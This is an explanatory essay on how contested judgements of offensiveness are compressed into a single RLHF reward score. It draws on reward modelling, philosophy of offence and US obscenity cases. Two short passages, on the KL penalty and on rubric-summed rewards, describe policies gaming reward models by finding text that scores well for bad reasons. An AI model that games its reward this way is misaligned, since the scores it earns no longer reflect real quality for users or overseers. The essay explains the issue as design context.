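# Encoding offensiveness and other contested judgements in a single reward score

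## How judgements about replies become a reward score

A reward model is a program that scores any reply to any prompt. Developers use reward models to train language models, which are systems such as ChatGPT and Claude that write text in answer to a user's prompt. The language model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring replies more likely. In the best-known version of this procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward model learns from people's judgements of replies. These people are called annotators, though a second language model now often does their job.

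Annotators judge, among other things, whether a reply is offensive. People who understand that word still disagree about what it covers, and so do whole communities. Yet the usual result is a scalar reward, a single number for each reply that ranks any two replies to the same prompt. Courts faced a similar difficulty in defining obscenity, from an English ruling of 1868 onward, and had to decide whose reaction counts and how many criteria to apply. In machine learning, the difficulty starts when an annotator chooses between two pieces of text.

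### One pair of replies, from prompt to policy

Suppose a user asks for a short comic toast for a brother's fortieth birthday, and the language model writes two. Reply A teases the brother about his taste in music, and reply B makes fun of his weight. An annotator reads both and picks A. This choice adds one record to the training data, showing that A was preferred to B for this prompt.

Developers ask people to compare replies because recognising an acceptable reply is far easier than writing down what makes it acceptable. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) gives this as the reason the field moved from specifying good behaviour to learning it from judgements of examples.

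The public template for the remaining steps is InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes how a team at OpenAI built it with about 40 contractors. The team first trained an existing model, GPT-3, to imitate sample answers that the contractors had written. Contractors also ranked between four and nine replies to each of about 33,000 further prompts, and the team split every ranking into pairs, so nine replies yielded 36 comparisons. The team used those pairs to train the reward model, a language model with its last layer replaced by one that outputs a single number. In the final stage, the policy (the language model being trained) wrote replies to about 31,000 prompts, the reward model scored them in place of human annotators, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusted the policy.

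Annotators usually work from annotation guidelines, written instructions on what to judge and how. Under the guidelines for InstructGPT's final evaluations, replies should be helpful, truthful and harmless, and "offensive language" is among the things a harmless reply avoids. In an early Anthropic project, described in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) mostly let crowdworkers decide for themselves what counted as harmful.

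OpenAI and Anthropic both trained their reward models on only part of what labellers recorded. OpenAI's labelling page asked yes-or-no questions about each reply, including whether it contained sexual content and whether it denigrated a protected class, but the formula that trained the reward model uses only the ranking. The page also encouraged contractors to mark ties, which the team then dropped from training. At Anthropic, crowdworkers could indicate how strongly they preferred one reply. Bai and colleagues dropped the pairs with the weakest preferences and weighted the rest equally, so a mild preference just above the cut-off counted as much as revulsion at the rejected reply. In *Lecture 8* of a 2026 course on RLHF, Lambert reports that almost everyone still reduces comparisons to "chosen" and "rejected" before training.

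### The Bradley–Terry model and the training objective

A pile of choices is not yet a score. The bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952, now known as the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each reply a score r and ties the chance of a choice to the difference between two scores:

P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t))

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into a probability. It equals 0.5 at zero and approaches 1 for large positive numbers and 0 for large negative ones. If the music toast scores 1.5 and the weight toast 0.5, the difference is 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. The model then predicts that annotators will pick the music toast about 73 times in 100. A difference of 2 would raise this to about 88 times in 100, and a difference of 3 to about 95.

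Training uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from recorded choices. For each choice, it computes a penalty, −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), and adjusts the reward model to reduce the total. With the scores above, an annotator who picks the music toast adds a penalty of 0.31, and one who picks the weight toast adds 1.31, so unexpected choices change the scores more. Few pairs get a hundred judgements, so the reward model has to generalise from one pair to similar pairs, and eventually to replies that no annotator has read.

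The predictions depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 give the same prediction as scores of 1.5 and 0.5. Because the scale has no natural zero, Ouyang and colleagues set one by shifting the scores until the contractors' own sample answers averaged zero. A Bradley–Terry score can place the weight toast below the music toast, but the comparisons don't establish a score below which a toast is unacceptably offensive.

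The formula can predict annotators' choices well. When Bai and colleagues compared predicted with actual choices, reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated, and models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness data were slightly under-confident. That result applies to the pool of crowdworkers as a whole. The model uses the same r for everybody, and Halpern and colleagues observe that when annotators conflict, the usual interpretation treats their choices as noisy observations of a common truth.

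Policy training then maximises the score, less a charge for drifting away from the starting model:

maximise the average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

Here x is a prompt, y is a reply that the policy π writes to it, and π₀ is the model before this stage of training. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. It is the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability of writing a reply and the starting model's, averaged over the policy's own replies. It is zero when the two models behave identically. The constant β sets how strongly the policy is penalised for moving away from π₀. The penalty is needed because a reward model is reliable only for replies that resemble those it was trained on, and a policy that moves far enough from π₀ will find text that scores well for bad reasons. Ouyang and colleagues set β to 0.02, while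 Bai and colleagues used 0.001 and suspected that they could do without the penalty.

The objective has an exact solution for an ideal policy that can represent any distribution over replies. The probability of each reply is its probability under the starting model, multiplied by e^(r/β) and rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. If the starting model was equally likely to write either toast and β is 1, a reward difference of 1 makes the music toast 2.7 times as likely as the other. With β at 0.1, it becomes about 22,000 times as likely. Real training stops well short of this ideal but pushes the policy in the same direction, so a preference that 27 annotators in 100 did not share can become a near-certainty in what the policy writes.

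The formula does not require the score to be used as the reward. It was designed to predict choices between replies, and a score that does this is not necessarily the right thing to maximise. Bai and colleagues write that there is "no good reason" to use the score directly as the reward, except that earlier work had done so, and suggest that punishing bad replies more heavily might be better.

### How often annotators agree

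Inter-annotator agreement measures how consistently different annotators give the same answer. When annotators choose between two replies, the simplest measure is the percentage of pairs on which two annotators pick the same reply. If they picked at random, they would agree on 50% of pairs on average.

Published rates of agreement between annotators are mostly between 70% and 80%. InstructGPT's training contractors agreed with one another 72.6% of the time, and a separate group who produced no training data agreed 77.3% of the time. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), an earlier OpenAI paper on machine-written summaries, reports 72% agreement for its training data. Its rates ranged from about 65%, for the least proficient annotators on the hardest comparisons, to about 85%. Anthropic's researchers agreed with its crowdworkers only about 63% of the time.

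Better training of annotators would not eliminate disagreement. *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences* (2019) reports significant disagreement even between people who understood the task in a similar way and were trying to be consistent, because many comparisons had no clear right answer.

A single percentage also doesn't show how disagreement is spread across pairs. Agreement would be 73% if annotators split about 84 to 16 on every pair, or if they were unanimous on 46% of pairs and evenly divided on the rest. The second possibility is more worrying for contested judgements, because the even splits might be concentrated on jokes, insults and political remarks. Overall figures can't show whether this is the case, because such material is a small part of the data. Only 6.9% of the prompts in InstructGPT's reward-model training set carried a label for sensitive content.

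### A literal scale of offensiveness

A reward model's score combines offensiveness with helpfulness, accuracy, style and everything else that affects an annotator's choice. To study offensive language separately, Hada, Sudhir and colleagues (2021)HTML built *Ruddit*, a dataset of 6,000 English Reddit comments, each scored from −1 (maximally supportive) to 1 (maximally offensive). It shows how judgements of offensiveness alone can be turned into a number.

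Annotators saw four comments at a time and chose the most offensive and the least offensive. These two choices settle five of the six possible pairs, because if A is the most offensive and D the least, only the order of B and C is unknown. Each comment appeared in eight different groups of four, and six people judged each group, which makes 48 judgements per comment. The annotators were 725 people living in the United States. The instructions described offensive comments broadly, from name-calling to hurtful sarcasm, and told annotators to follow their instincts.

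A comment's score is the share of judgements in which annotators picked it as most offensive, minus the share in which they picked it as least offensive. A comment picked as most offensive in 30 of 48 judgements and as least offensive in 6 would score 0.5.

Disagreement over two similar comments rightly brings their scores closer together, so ordinary agreement figures are a poor measure of reliability here. Hada and colleagues instead measured split-half reliability. They randomly split the judgements of each group into two halves, computed a full set of scores from each half, and correlated the two sets. Over 100 repetitions, the average correlation was 0.88, where 1 would mean identical results. Language models could also learn the scale. The predictions of the best of three models had a correlation of 0.89 with the scores of comments held back from its training, and its errors were largest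 in the middle of the range.

The 0.88 is good evidence that a similar crowd would produce a similar scale, but it is no evidence that the crowd's members agree with one another, because the averages of a divided population are also stable as long as the division stays the same. The researchers also selected the crowd partly for agreement. They had answered about 5% of the questions themselves, and they discarded all the work of anyone who matched fewer than 70% of their answers. They warn that their scores are not the "correct" values and that other groups may find the same comments more or less offensive.

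The scoring rule can give very different comments the same or nearly the same score. A comment picked as most offensive in half its judgements and least offensive in the other half scores exactly 0, the same as a comment never picked as either. Three comments in the published sample score 0.438, 0.457 and 0.458. One mocks somebody's appearance with a reference to a lesbian mechanic, another is a pun that treats being gay as an illness, and the last looks forward to disease killing people who refuse vaccines. The Ruddit release also includes the individual judgements, so a researcher can go back and look for differences between such comments, but a policy trained on the score alone cannot.

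### Where the scores come from now

Reinforcement learning has helped language models most on tasks where a program can check the answer, as a compiler checks code. No such program exists for offensiveness, and human annotators are slow and expensive, so developers use other language models for much of the judging. This is called AI feedback.

One form relies on written principles. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, trace it to Constitutional AI, which Anthropic introduced in 2022. A language model criticises replies or chooses between them using a fixed list of principles, called the constitution, that applies to every prompt. Its choices can then train a reward model just as a person's would. In the birthday example, a model is given both toasts and a principle such as "choose the less demeaning reply", and it picks one. The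 reward model is then trained on that choice using the Bradley–Terry formula.

A rubric is a checklist for one prompt or one type of task. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), a language model drafts the list from a question and a reference answer, marks each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, and gives it a weight. A second model then checks a reply against the list. According to Shan and Shao, the standard way to combine the results is to multiply the score on each criterion by its weight and add up the products.

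A rubric for the toast might have three criteria: it fits the occasion (weight 4), it is funny (weight 3), and it demeans nobody (weight 3). A kind but flat toast meets the first and third and scores 7 out of 10. A funny but cruel one meets the first and second and also scores 7. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) identifies such ties as a weakness of the usual method, a weighted average. The paper's alternative, adapted from the statistics of exams, estimates how hard each criterion is and how sharply it separates good replies from poor ones, then finds the overall quality that best explains a reply's full pattern of passes and failures. In a test with OpenAI's GPT-5.5 as the judge, this raised the share of satisfied criteria by 1.7 percentage points over the weighted average, with one training run for each method. It can separate replies that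 used to tie, but it still produces a single number and assumes that all the criteria reflect one shared quality. That assumption may be fair for medical and scientific questions, which made up much of the test, but it looks doubtful for a comic toast, since the crueller joke is sometimes the funnier one.

Combining criteria into one score can do damage even when every criterion is sensible. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes policies trained on the sum of their scores on individual criteria. They learned to satisfy more of the criteria, but their answers became less appropriate than the untrained model's, as measured on physicians' criteria kept out of training. Having the judge score the same criteria together as one list, with their wording unchanged, recovered nearly 40% of the loss.

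Not all training uses a scalar reward. Some methods keep a separate score for each criterion. Direct preference optimisation trains the policy on chosen and rejected replies without a separate reward model, although it still uses the Bradley–Terry formula, with a score implied by the policy's own probabilities. Documents and demonstrations also shape a model's conduct. Anthropic reported in 2026 that it aligns Claude through documents in keeping with its constitution, examples of good answers to difficult questions, and a varied set of reinforcement-learning tasks. But the usual reinforcement-learning algorithms need a numerical measure of how much better one reply did than another.

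So the two toasts enter policy training with rewards of 1.5 and 0.5. The annotators may have thought the joke about the brother's weight was cruel, or merely stale. Most of them may have leaned slightly the same way, or two groups of unequal size may have felt strongly in opposite directions. The policy changes in the same way in every case. Which differences between judgements does the score leave out, and at what step was each one lost?

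## What kind of concept offensiveness is

An annotator who marks the joke about the brother's weight as offensive may mean that she winced at it, that the brother would be hurt, or that such jokes are wrong. She could be right about one of these and mistaken about the others. If the form has a single box for all three, it doesn't record which she meant, so that information is lost before anyone computes a score.

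### Offence, harm and some neighbouring terms

Philosophers of law have worked hard to define offence because they wanted to know whether a state may punish people for causing it. The central work is *Offense to Others*, the second volume of *The Moral Limits of the Criminal Law* (Feinberg, 1988). Joel Feinberg treats offence as a state of mind that people dislike being in, such as disgust, shock, embarrassment or affront to one's beliefs. *Regulating Offense, Nurturing Offense* (Simpson, 2018) explains that these states all capture attention, so that a person near the cause can't help dwelling on it. Feinberg defines harm as a wrongful setback to someone's interests. Unlike offence, which has to be felt, harm can happen to people without their knowledge, for example when they lose a job because of a false rumour.

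In ordinary usage, a text must do more than cause a feeling of offence to count as offensive. Simester and von Hirsch (2002), in *Rethinking the Offense Principle*, imagine someone who objects to a stranger's garish orange tie. His irritation is real, but it doesn't make the tie offensive. Calling conduct offensive amounts to accusing someone of misconduct, so the accuser needs a reason beyond his own dislike, for instance that the stranger wore the tie to an Irish society's St Patrick's Day ball as an insult.

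A text can be offensive because it causes offence or because it warrants offence, meaning that it gives people good reason to feel it. Often it does both, but it can do either alone. Ruddit told annotators to follow their instincts, and instructions like this don't specify which kind of offensiveness to judge.

Toxicity, the usual term in comment moderation, is defined more narrowly, as a rude, disrespectful or unreasonable comment that is likely to make people leave a discussion. Díaz, Amironesei and colleagues (2022), in *Accounting for Offensive Speech as a Practice of Resistance*, point out that people who put up with slights every day may take offence and stay. They add that the definition suits platforms that want to keep their users. Hate speech is derogatory language aimed at people because of a characteristic such as race or religion. The orange tie may offend people at the ball,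 but it is not hate speech unless it attacks the Irish as such, and hate speech may please everyone who hears it. Berezin, Farahbakhsh and Crespi (2025), in *Redefining Toxicity*, describe definitions based on harm, the ideas expressed, the words used or the denial of dignity, and they find fault with all four. Obscenity mostly concerns sex, and US law has a three-part test for it.

### Feinberg's bus

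Feinberg asks his reader to imagine riding a bus to an important appointment. Nearby passengers drool and belch, eat vomit, perform sex acts with an animal or mutilate a corpse. The reader comes to no harm, but Feinberg expects her to agree that the state may intervene in at least some of these cases. He argues that such acts, like a stench or a piercing noise from next door, take over her attention in a place she can't reasonably be expected to leave, and so restrict her freedom. He concludes that preventing serious offence is always a good reason for a criminal law, though other reasons can outweigh it.

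The strength of that reason depends on several factors:

- Extent: how many people the conduct offends, and how intensely.
- Avoidability: a pornographic film in an adult cinema troubles fewer people than the same film on a wall in the street.
- Consent: people who chose the experience have a weaker complaint.
- The value of the conduct, both to the person who engages in it and to society. Feinberg counts free expression as socially valuable in itself.

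He also considers whether the person acted from malice and could have done the same thing elsewhere with less offence.

An annotator comparing two toasts can judge how nasty the weight joke is, but she can't see much of what Feinberg would consider. She doesn't know whether the brother would welcome the joke, or whether he will hear it alone or in front of sixty guests. The user who asked for a comic toast has consented to some jokes, but the brother hasn't.

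Feinberg's test doesn't require offence to be reasonable, a weakness that matters for any method based on counting reactions. He thinks a ban may be justified even when it protects unreasonable sensibilities, if virtually everyone is intensely offended and the conduct has hardly any value. Simester and von Hirsch call this a type of "aesthetic majoritarianism" and argue that the test would let a state ban begging once it irritated enough people. They would require both affront and a valid reason for objecting, such as contemptuous treatment. Ruddit's scores don't include a check on reasons either.

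### Five reasons for disagreement

Two annotators may label the weight joke differently for at least five reasons.

| Reason | How it might arise | What would settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Vagueness at the border | Both find the joke slightly mean, and they differ over whether "slightly" is enough | A fixed cut-off |
| Missing context | One pictures a brother who jokes about his own weight, the other a brother with an eating disorder | Facts about the brother |
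| Different reactions | One endured such jokes at school and winces, while the other feels nothing | Nothing, since both reports are true |
| Different community norms | One grew up where guests tease the host, the other where nobody mentions a person's body | A decision about whose norms apply |
| Dispute over what the concept is for | One thinks "offensive" should mark hurt feelings, so the joke is fine if the brother laughs. The other thinks it should mark contempt for fat people, whoever laughs | Argument, possibly without end |

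Several of these can operate at once, and the recorded choice doesn't show which. Feinberg's account best fits differences in reaction, because it treats offence as a feeling, and feelings vary. Other philosophical ideas help with the rest.

The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart used the rule "no vehicles in the park" to explain why it can be uncertain whether a rule applies. A car is plainly a vehicle, but a skateboard may or may not be. As Bix (1991) sets out, Hart held that legal rules have a core of plain meaning, and that applying them often depends on how far a general word extends. Hart called this feature open texture, a term he took from the philosopher Friedrich Waismann. Waismann had used it for something slightly different from vagueness, the possibility that even a word with no doubtful cases today can acquire them when something unforeseen turns up. *Friedrich Waismann's Open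 Texture Argument* (2023) quotes his view that most empirical concepts are like this. Offensiveness already has doubtful cases, and new ones arise whenever people give an emoji or a harmless phrase a second meaning.

Open texture leaves a term's core cases settled. Lon Fuller doubted even that in his 1958 exchange with Hart, which Schauer (2008) revisits in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Fuller's counterexample was a military truck that local people want to mount in the park as a war memorial. The truck is a vehicle by any definition, but the rule against vehicles may not have been meant to keep it out. Fuller concluded that the language of a rule could never determine an outcome by itself. For offensive language, this is the problem of missing context, which affects the most flagrant words as well as the borderline ones.

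Thick concepts, which combine description with evaluation, make differences between communities easier to understand. "Cruel" and "rude" express thick concepts, whereas "bad" evaluates but describes almost nothing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* recounts Philippa Foot's argument that anyone who accepts that an act causes offence by indicating a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude. Her critics replied with the example of "lewd". A person can agree that something is an overt sexual display and still refuse to call it lewd, because she rejects the sexual morality the word implies. Väyrynen, a philosopher who studies such refusals, cites Oscar Wilde, who was willing to call a story disgusting but said, when asked whether it was blasphemous, "'Blasphemous' is not a word of mine." An annotator's "no" can therefore mean either that the description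 doesn't fit or that she won't judge by that standard.

John McDowell argued that an outsider who didn't grasp the evaluative point of a community's word couldn't work out from neutral description alone where its members would apply it. If he is right, no checklist of neutral features, such as "contains a slur" or "mentions a religion", will match a community's use of "offensive". The success of language models on Ruddit is consistent with his argument, since they learned from thousands of the crowd's own evaluations. "Offensive" is also less specific than "lewd" or "blasphemous". It refers to a reaction without specifying the grounds for it, so communities with very different norms can share the word without noticing how differently they use it.

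### Essentially contested concepts

*Essentially Contested Concepts* (Gallie, 1956) is about disputes over what a concept is for. W. B. Gallie imagined a bowling championship with no points and no judges, in which "the champions" are whoever plays the game best. One team's supporters prize speed, another's direction, and another's spin. Each group knows that the others disagree but still insists that its own team are the true champions. Gallie thought that arguments about art, democracy and social justice are like this. One person thinks democracy is mainly the power to vote governments out, another thinks it is equal access to office, and another thinks it is continuous participation.

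W. B. Gallie set seven conditions for an essentially contested concept. The concept must credit someone with a valued achievement, the achievement must have several parts, people must be able to rank those parts differently, and the achievement must be open to change in ways nobody can predict. Users must also recognise that others contest their use, and see some point in the rival criteria. The last two conditions distinguish such a concept from a confused use of one word for different things. All sides must trace their use to an exemplar whose authority they accept, such as a tradition of democratic revolts, and their rivalry must plausibly help to develop what the exemplar achieved.

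Offensiveness meets some of these conditions. It has several parts, including the words, the intention, the target and the effect, and people rank them differently. But it is a fault rather than an achievement, and it has no obvious exemplar. Evnine (2014) argues in *Essentially Contested Concepts and Semantic Externalism* that the exemplar is the key to Gallie's theory and that other interpreters have wrongly played it down. If he is right, the lack of an exemplar is a serious failure. Respect is a better candidate because it is an achievement, people share examples of it, and a dispute about whether a joke is offensive is often a dispute about what respect requires. Offensiveness is at least contested in the looser sense that competent users of the concept disagree about how to apply it, and not merely by mistake.

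Gallie argued that such disputes can be rational even though no general principle will settle them, and this claim doesn't depend on all seven conditions. An argument may have force even for people it doesn't convert, and it may justify someone who is wavering in changing sides. This is a reason to doubt the interpretation Halpern and colleagues describe, in which conflicting choices are noisy observations of a common truth. An annotator who thinks contempt matters more than hurt isn't misreading the joke. Adding annotators would give a better estimate of how many people hold each view, but wouldn't show which view is right.

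### Offence as a relation

This makes it hard to treat offensiveness as a property of words. Díaz and colleagues propose that it arises in the relations between a message's sender, its recipients, others who come across it, and its target. One person can fill more than one of these roles. When a message meant for friends on a social network reaches strangers who don't share the friends' understandings, researchers call it context collapse. An annotator reading an isolated reply is in much the same position as those strangers.

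Berezin and colleagues define toxic speech by its reception, as speech that causes stress by contradicting accepted norms in its context. A profane message in Chinese therefore has low toxicity if its recipient can't read Chinese. They propose measuring toxicity by the proportion of replies that express negative sentiment. This measure adapts to local humour and dialect, and they tested it on a Reddit community that encourages African-American Vernacular English, which toxicity detectors often misclassify as abuse. But the measure also adapts to local prejudice, so a sexist post in a forum of sexists who approve of it might get no negative replies and score zero.

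Díaz and colleagues consider a similar case, in which two homophobic people happily trade anti-gay slurs. Both consent, but the people the slurs refer to are absent and their view matters too, so consent between speaker and listener can't be enough to make the exchange harmless. Describing the relations shows what information an annotator lacks, but not whose reaction should count when the listener laughs and the target objects.

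### Four difficult texts

A drag queen congratulates a friend online and calls her by an anti-gay slur. Díaz and colleagues describe this as mock impoliteness, a form of bonding that also prepares people for real abuse. They discuss earlier research in which Perspective, a widely used toxicity detector, gave high scores to drag queens' playful tweets and low scores to some racist tweets by white supremacists. Missing context explains most of the error, but people can still disagree when they know the context. A newcomer to the drag scene may mistake the insult for malice, and other members may dislike the practice. Some people would also argue that nobody should use the word at all, which is a dispute about the purpose of calling it offensive.

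A history teacher's handout that quotes the same sort of word from a segregationist's speech resembles Fuller's truck. The word is as flagrant as any, but the teacher mentions it without using it against anyone. Most disagreement should disappear once annotators know the setting. The handout can still offend a pupil from the group the word once targeted, without the teacher having done wrong. Some of Feinberg's factors favour the handout and others count against it. The lesson has great value, but pupils can't easily leave the room, and the teacher could make most of the same points with the word partly blanked out.

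More context does little to resolve disagreements about whether satire of a religion is offensive. Both sides of the controversies over *The Satanic Verses*, the Danish cartoons of 2005 and *Charlie Hebdo* could know exactly what had been published and still disagree. In Simpson's account, the offended people belonged to religious minorities whose objects of reverence meant little to the mainstream. One side judges the works by the concept of blasphemy, which the other declines to use. Nor does it resolve the disagreement that nobody has to buy a magazine. Feinberg recognised that what he called profound offence is unlike a nuisance, because people can feel it just from knowing that something has been done. He would probably protect the satire because of the weight he gives free expression. A believer could agree that the law should protect the cartoons and still think them deeply offensive.

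The last text, "She argues well for a woman", contains no offensive word. Neither does "Women, back to the kitchen!", an example from Berezin and colleagues that a filter based on derogatory vocabulary would miss. The remark about arguing is harder to judge, because the speaker may intend a compliment and the woman may take it as one. Someone who thinks offensiveness is about hurt feelings will then not find the remark offensive, while someone who thinks it is about contempt will say that the remark warrants offence even if nobody feels any, which is the reverse of the history handout. Community norms and vagueness add to the disagreement, since listeners differ over how much condescension an ordinary compliment may contain.

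### An experiment with four value groups

In *The Relevance of Value Systems for Offensive Language Detection*, Wiegand, Eder and Ruppenhofer (2026) tested how much values alone change judgements of offensiveness when the wording is neutral. They put 212 controversial topics, such as guns, pornography and eating meat, into 12 sentence patterns, from "(S)he approves of" the thing to "(S)he prevents other people from" doing it. None of the 2,532 sentences contained an insult or criticised the person described.

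The raters were about 250 English speakers in the United States, recruited as committed Christians, conservatives, liberals or ecologically conscious people. They imagined overhearing someone say the sentence about a friend who shared their values, and reported whether they found it offensive. Five people from each group judged every sentence, and the majority decided the group's label.

Of the sentences, 1,339 offended at least one group, but only 152 offended all four. Casino gambling mostly offended Christians, critical race theory offended conservatives, fast fashion offended the ecologically conscious, and Fox News offended liberals. The friend's type of involvement also mattered. Liberals were offended by 63% of the sentences about preventing others from doing something, and Christians by 23%. A sentence tended to offend a group when it linked the friend to something the group disliked,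 or set the friend against something the group liked.

Some of the disagreement is noise. For a sample of 200 sentences, the researchers compared each group's original majority labels with those of a second panel from the same group. Agreement was at least 0.61, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The labels of Christians and conservatives correlated at 0.58, which suggests that those two groups differed little more than two panels from one group might. The contrast between Christians and liberals is better evidence of a real difference, because it follows a consistent pattern across many topics. The design also can't separate the target's values from the listener's, since the imagined friend always shared the rater's outlook.

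Wiegand and colleagues then asked language models to predict the labels and scored them with F1, a measure out of 100 that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 68.5 when asked what would offend "the average person" and 75.0 when told which group to consider. Individual raters scored 81.2 against their own group's majority, even though their votes had helped to form it. Naming the group therefore recovers some of the information an average leaves out, but raters within the groups also disagreed with each other.

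### Are most judgements easy?

These examples may be unrepresentative. Almost everyone agrees that screaming racial abuse at a stranger is offensive and that a bread recipe isn't, and the word would be useless if people disputed every use of it. The evidence partly supports this objection. Wiegand and colleagues also sampled 500 sentences containing "accused of" from a collection of web pages, and asked people whether what the person was accused of was generally seen as offensive. For 60% the majority said yes, as with fraud and murder. The other 40%, such as being gay or not loving Christ, were offensive only under particular values. In the main experiment, which used topics chosen for controversy, the four groups still gave the same verdict on about 53% of sentences, mostly that they were not offensive.

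A single score probably loses little in cases like these. But the proportion of easy cases depends on which texts people judge, and accusations are not much like a language model's replies. A model that has learned to imitate careful answers will rarely write plain abuse, so annotators will more often choose between two mild jokes. That choice can be hard even when both jokes are clearly acceptable.

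Wide agreement is weak evidence that a case is easy when the people who disagree belong to a small minority. Much of the mainstream saw nothing wrong with the Danish cartoons of Muhammad, so they might have looked like an easy case in a poll of the general public, even though many Muslims found them deeply offensive.

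## How courts tried to define obscenity

A judge who rules that a book is obscene usually has to explain why, unlike an annotator who marks a joke as offensive, and colleagues who disagree can publish their own reasons. The obscenity cases are therefore a long written record of people trying to define a contested concept and arguing about the result. The definition matters in the United States because the First Amendment protects most speech about sex but not obscenity, and people who sell obscene material can go to prison.

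The main tests, one English and seven American, differ in whose reaction counts, how much of the work a court considers, what quality it looks for and what can keep the work from being ruled obscene. "Prurient interest", a phrase in several of them, means roughly a shameful or morbid interest in sex.

| Test | Whose reaction | Passage or whole | Quality judged | What excuses the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
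| Hicklin (1868) | People most open to corruption | Any passage | Tendency to deprave and corrupt | Nothing, not even a good motive |
| Kennerley (1913), a proposal | The average conscience of the time, as found by a jury | Left open | Going past the community's current compromise between candour and shame | Perhaps honest relevance to innocent ideas |
| Ulysses (1933) | A person with average sexual instincts | Whole | Tendency to arouse lust | No separate excuse, though sincerity counted |
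| Roth (1957) | The average person, applying community standards | Whole | Appeal to prurient interest | No separate excuse |
| Stewart in Jacobellis (1964) | The judge | Whole | Being hard-core pornography | Not stated |
| Memoirs (1966) | The average person and the community | Whole | Prurient appeal and patent offensiveness | Any redeeming social value |
| Miller (1973) | The average person, applying community standards | Whole | Prurient appeal, and a patently offensive depiction of sexual conduct that state law defines | Serious literary, artistic, political or scientific value |
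| Pope (1987) | As in Miller, except that a reasonable person judges value | Whole | As in Miller | As in Miller |

### From the most corruptible reader to the average one

The pamphlets in the Hicklin case came from an anti-Catholic group, the Protestant Electoral Union, which had reprinted passages by Catholic theologians in Latin with English translations. Local authorities seized more than 250 copies. The court accepted that the group meant well but found the pamphlet obscene because it thought the second half would put impure thoughts into the minds of the young. Under the Hicklin test, as Alan Miller notes in *The Problem of Obscenity* (2024), the most susceptible members of society set the limit for everyone, and a single excerpt could condemn a whole work. American courts soon adopted both rules. In an 1879 trial, the judge refused to let the defence introduce other passages from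 the book, ruling that they were irrelevant.

Learned Hand, a federal judge in New York, thought in 1913 that he had to follow Hicklin, so he let a jury consider two pages of a novel published by Mitchell Kennerley. But his opinion attacked the test for reducing the treatment of sex to the standard of "a child's library" for the supposed benefit of a few people who would misuse anything. He suggested that "obscene" should mark "the present critical point in the compromise between candor and shame". A jury would find that point in each case, much as jurors in a negligence case decide how careful a reasonable person would have been. On this view, obscenity depends on what a community accepts at a given time, so the same book can become acceptable later.

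Twenty years later Judge John Woolsey had to decide whether James Joyce's *Ulysses* could enter the country. He read the whole book, then considered its effect on a person with average sexual instincts. Woolsey worried that his own reaction might be peculiar to him, so he separately asked two friends, neither of whom knew he was consulting the other. Both agreed with him that the book didn't arouse lust. His procedure resembled data labelling with three annotators, two of them chosen by the third, who all agreed. Woolsey also distinguished disgust from lust, though the word "offensive" can cover both. He found parts of *Ulysses* nauseating but none of it aphrodisiac, and only arousing lust would have made it obscene.

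An appeals court upheld his ruling in 1934. Augustus Hand, Learned Hand's cousin, wrote that a sincere work was obscene only if erotic matter was its "dominant note". By 1940 the same court was calling Hicklin an abandoned standard, although its rulings were binding only in its own part of the country.

The Supreme Court replaced the Hicklin test nationally in Roth, which combined the appeals of Samuel Roth, a New York publisher and bookseller, and David Alberts, who sold by post in California. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that obscenity was "utterly without redeeming social importance" and so had no constitutional protection. He rejected Hicklin because it also covered material that dealt with sex legitimately. Under the new test, a work was obscene if, by contemporary community standards, the dominant theme of the whole work appealed to the average person's prurient interest.

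Brennan didn't define those standards, but he approved what the trial judge had told Roth's jury. The jurors were to consider the community as a whole, including educated and uneducated, religious and irreligious people. They were not to ask how the work would affect only the young or the highly prudish, or whether it would leave sophisticated people unmoved. The Supreme Court later excluded children from the community but held, in 1978, that jurors couldn't leave out unusually sensitive or insensitive adults. As Miller notes, courts don't generally require evidence of what the community thinks, so each juror has to combine all those people's views in his or her head. It was also disputed which community jurors should consider.

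### "I know it when I see it"

In 1964 the Supreme Court reversed the conviction of Nico Jacobellis, an Ohio cinema manager, for showing Louis Malle's *The Lovers*, a French film with an explicit love scene near the end. Six justices voted to reverse, but no opinion had the support of more than two of them.

In an opinion barely a paragraph long, Potter Stewart concluded that the state could punish only hard-core pornography. He wrote that he would not try to define it and perhaps could never do so intelligibly, but "I know it when I see it". He found that the film in this case was not hard-core pornography.

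The phrase became famous as a joke about judges who make things up, which is a little unfair to Stewart. He had narrowed the category to hard-core pornography before declining to define it, and that is much easier to recognise than an appeal to prurient interest. Two years later, in another case, he gave an unsurprising description, mostly a list of photographs and films of sexual acts with no pretence of artistic value. But his 1964 vote had not depended on that description, and cinema operators could not have read it in advance.

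### Three justices' test, and then no test

Brennan tried again to define obscenity in 1966, in a case about *Memoirs of a Woman of Pleasure*, better known as *Fanny Hill*, which John Cleland had published in the 1740s. The highest court of Massachusetts had found the book obscene while accepting that it might have minimal literary value. Brennan thought this was a mistake. Under his test, a work was obscene only if its dominant theme appealed to prurient interest, it was patently offensive by community standards, and it was utterly without redeeming social value. He treated these as separate requirements, so a work with even a little social value was not obscene, however offensive it was.

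The last requirement changed the role that worthlessness had played in Roth. In 1957 Brennan had used it to explain why obscenity was unprotected. Now a prosecutor had to prove it about each book, which was difficult because nearly every book has some merit. Also, only three of the nine justices fully supported the Memoirs test.

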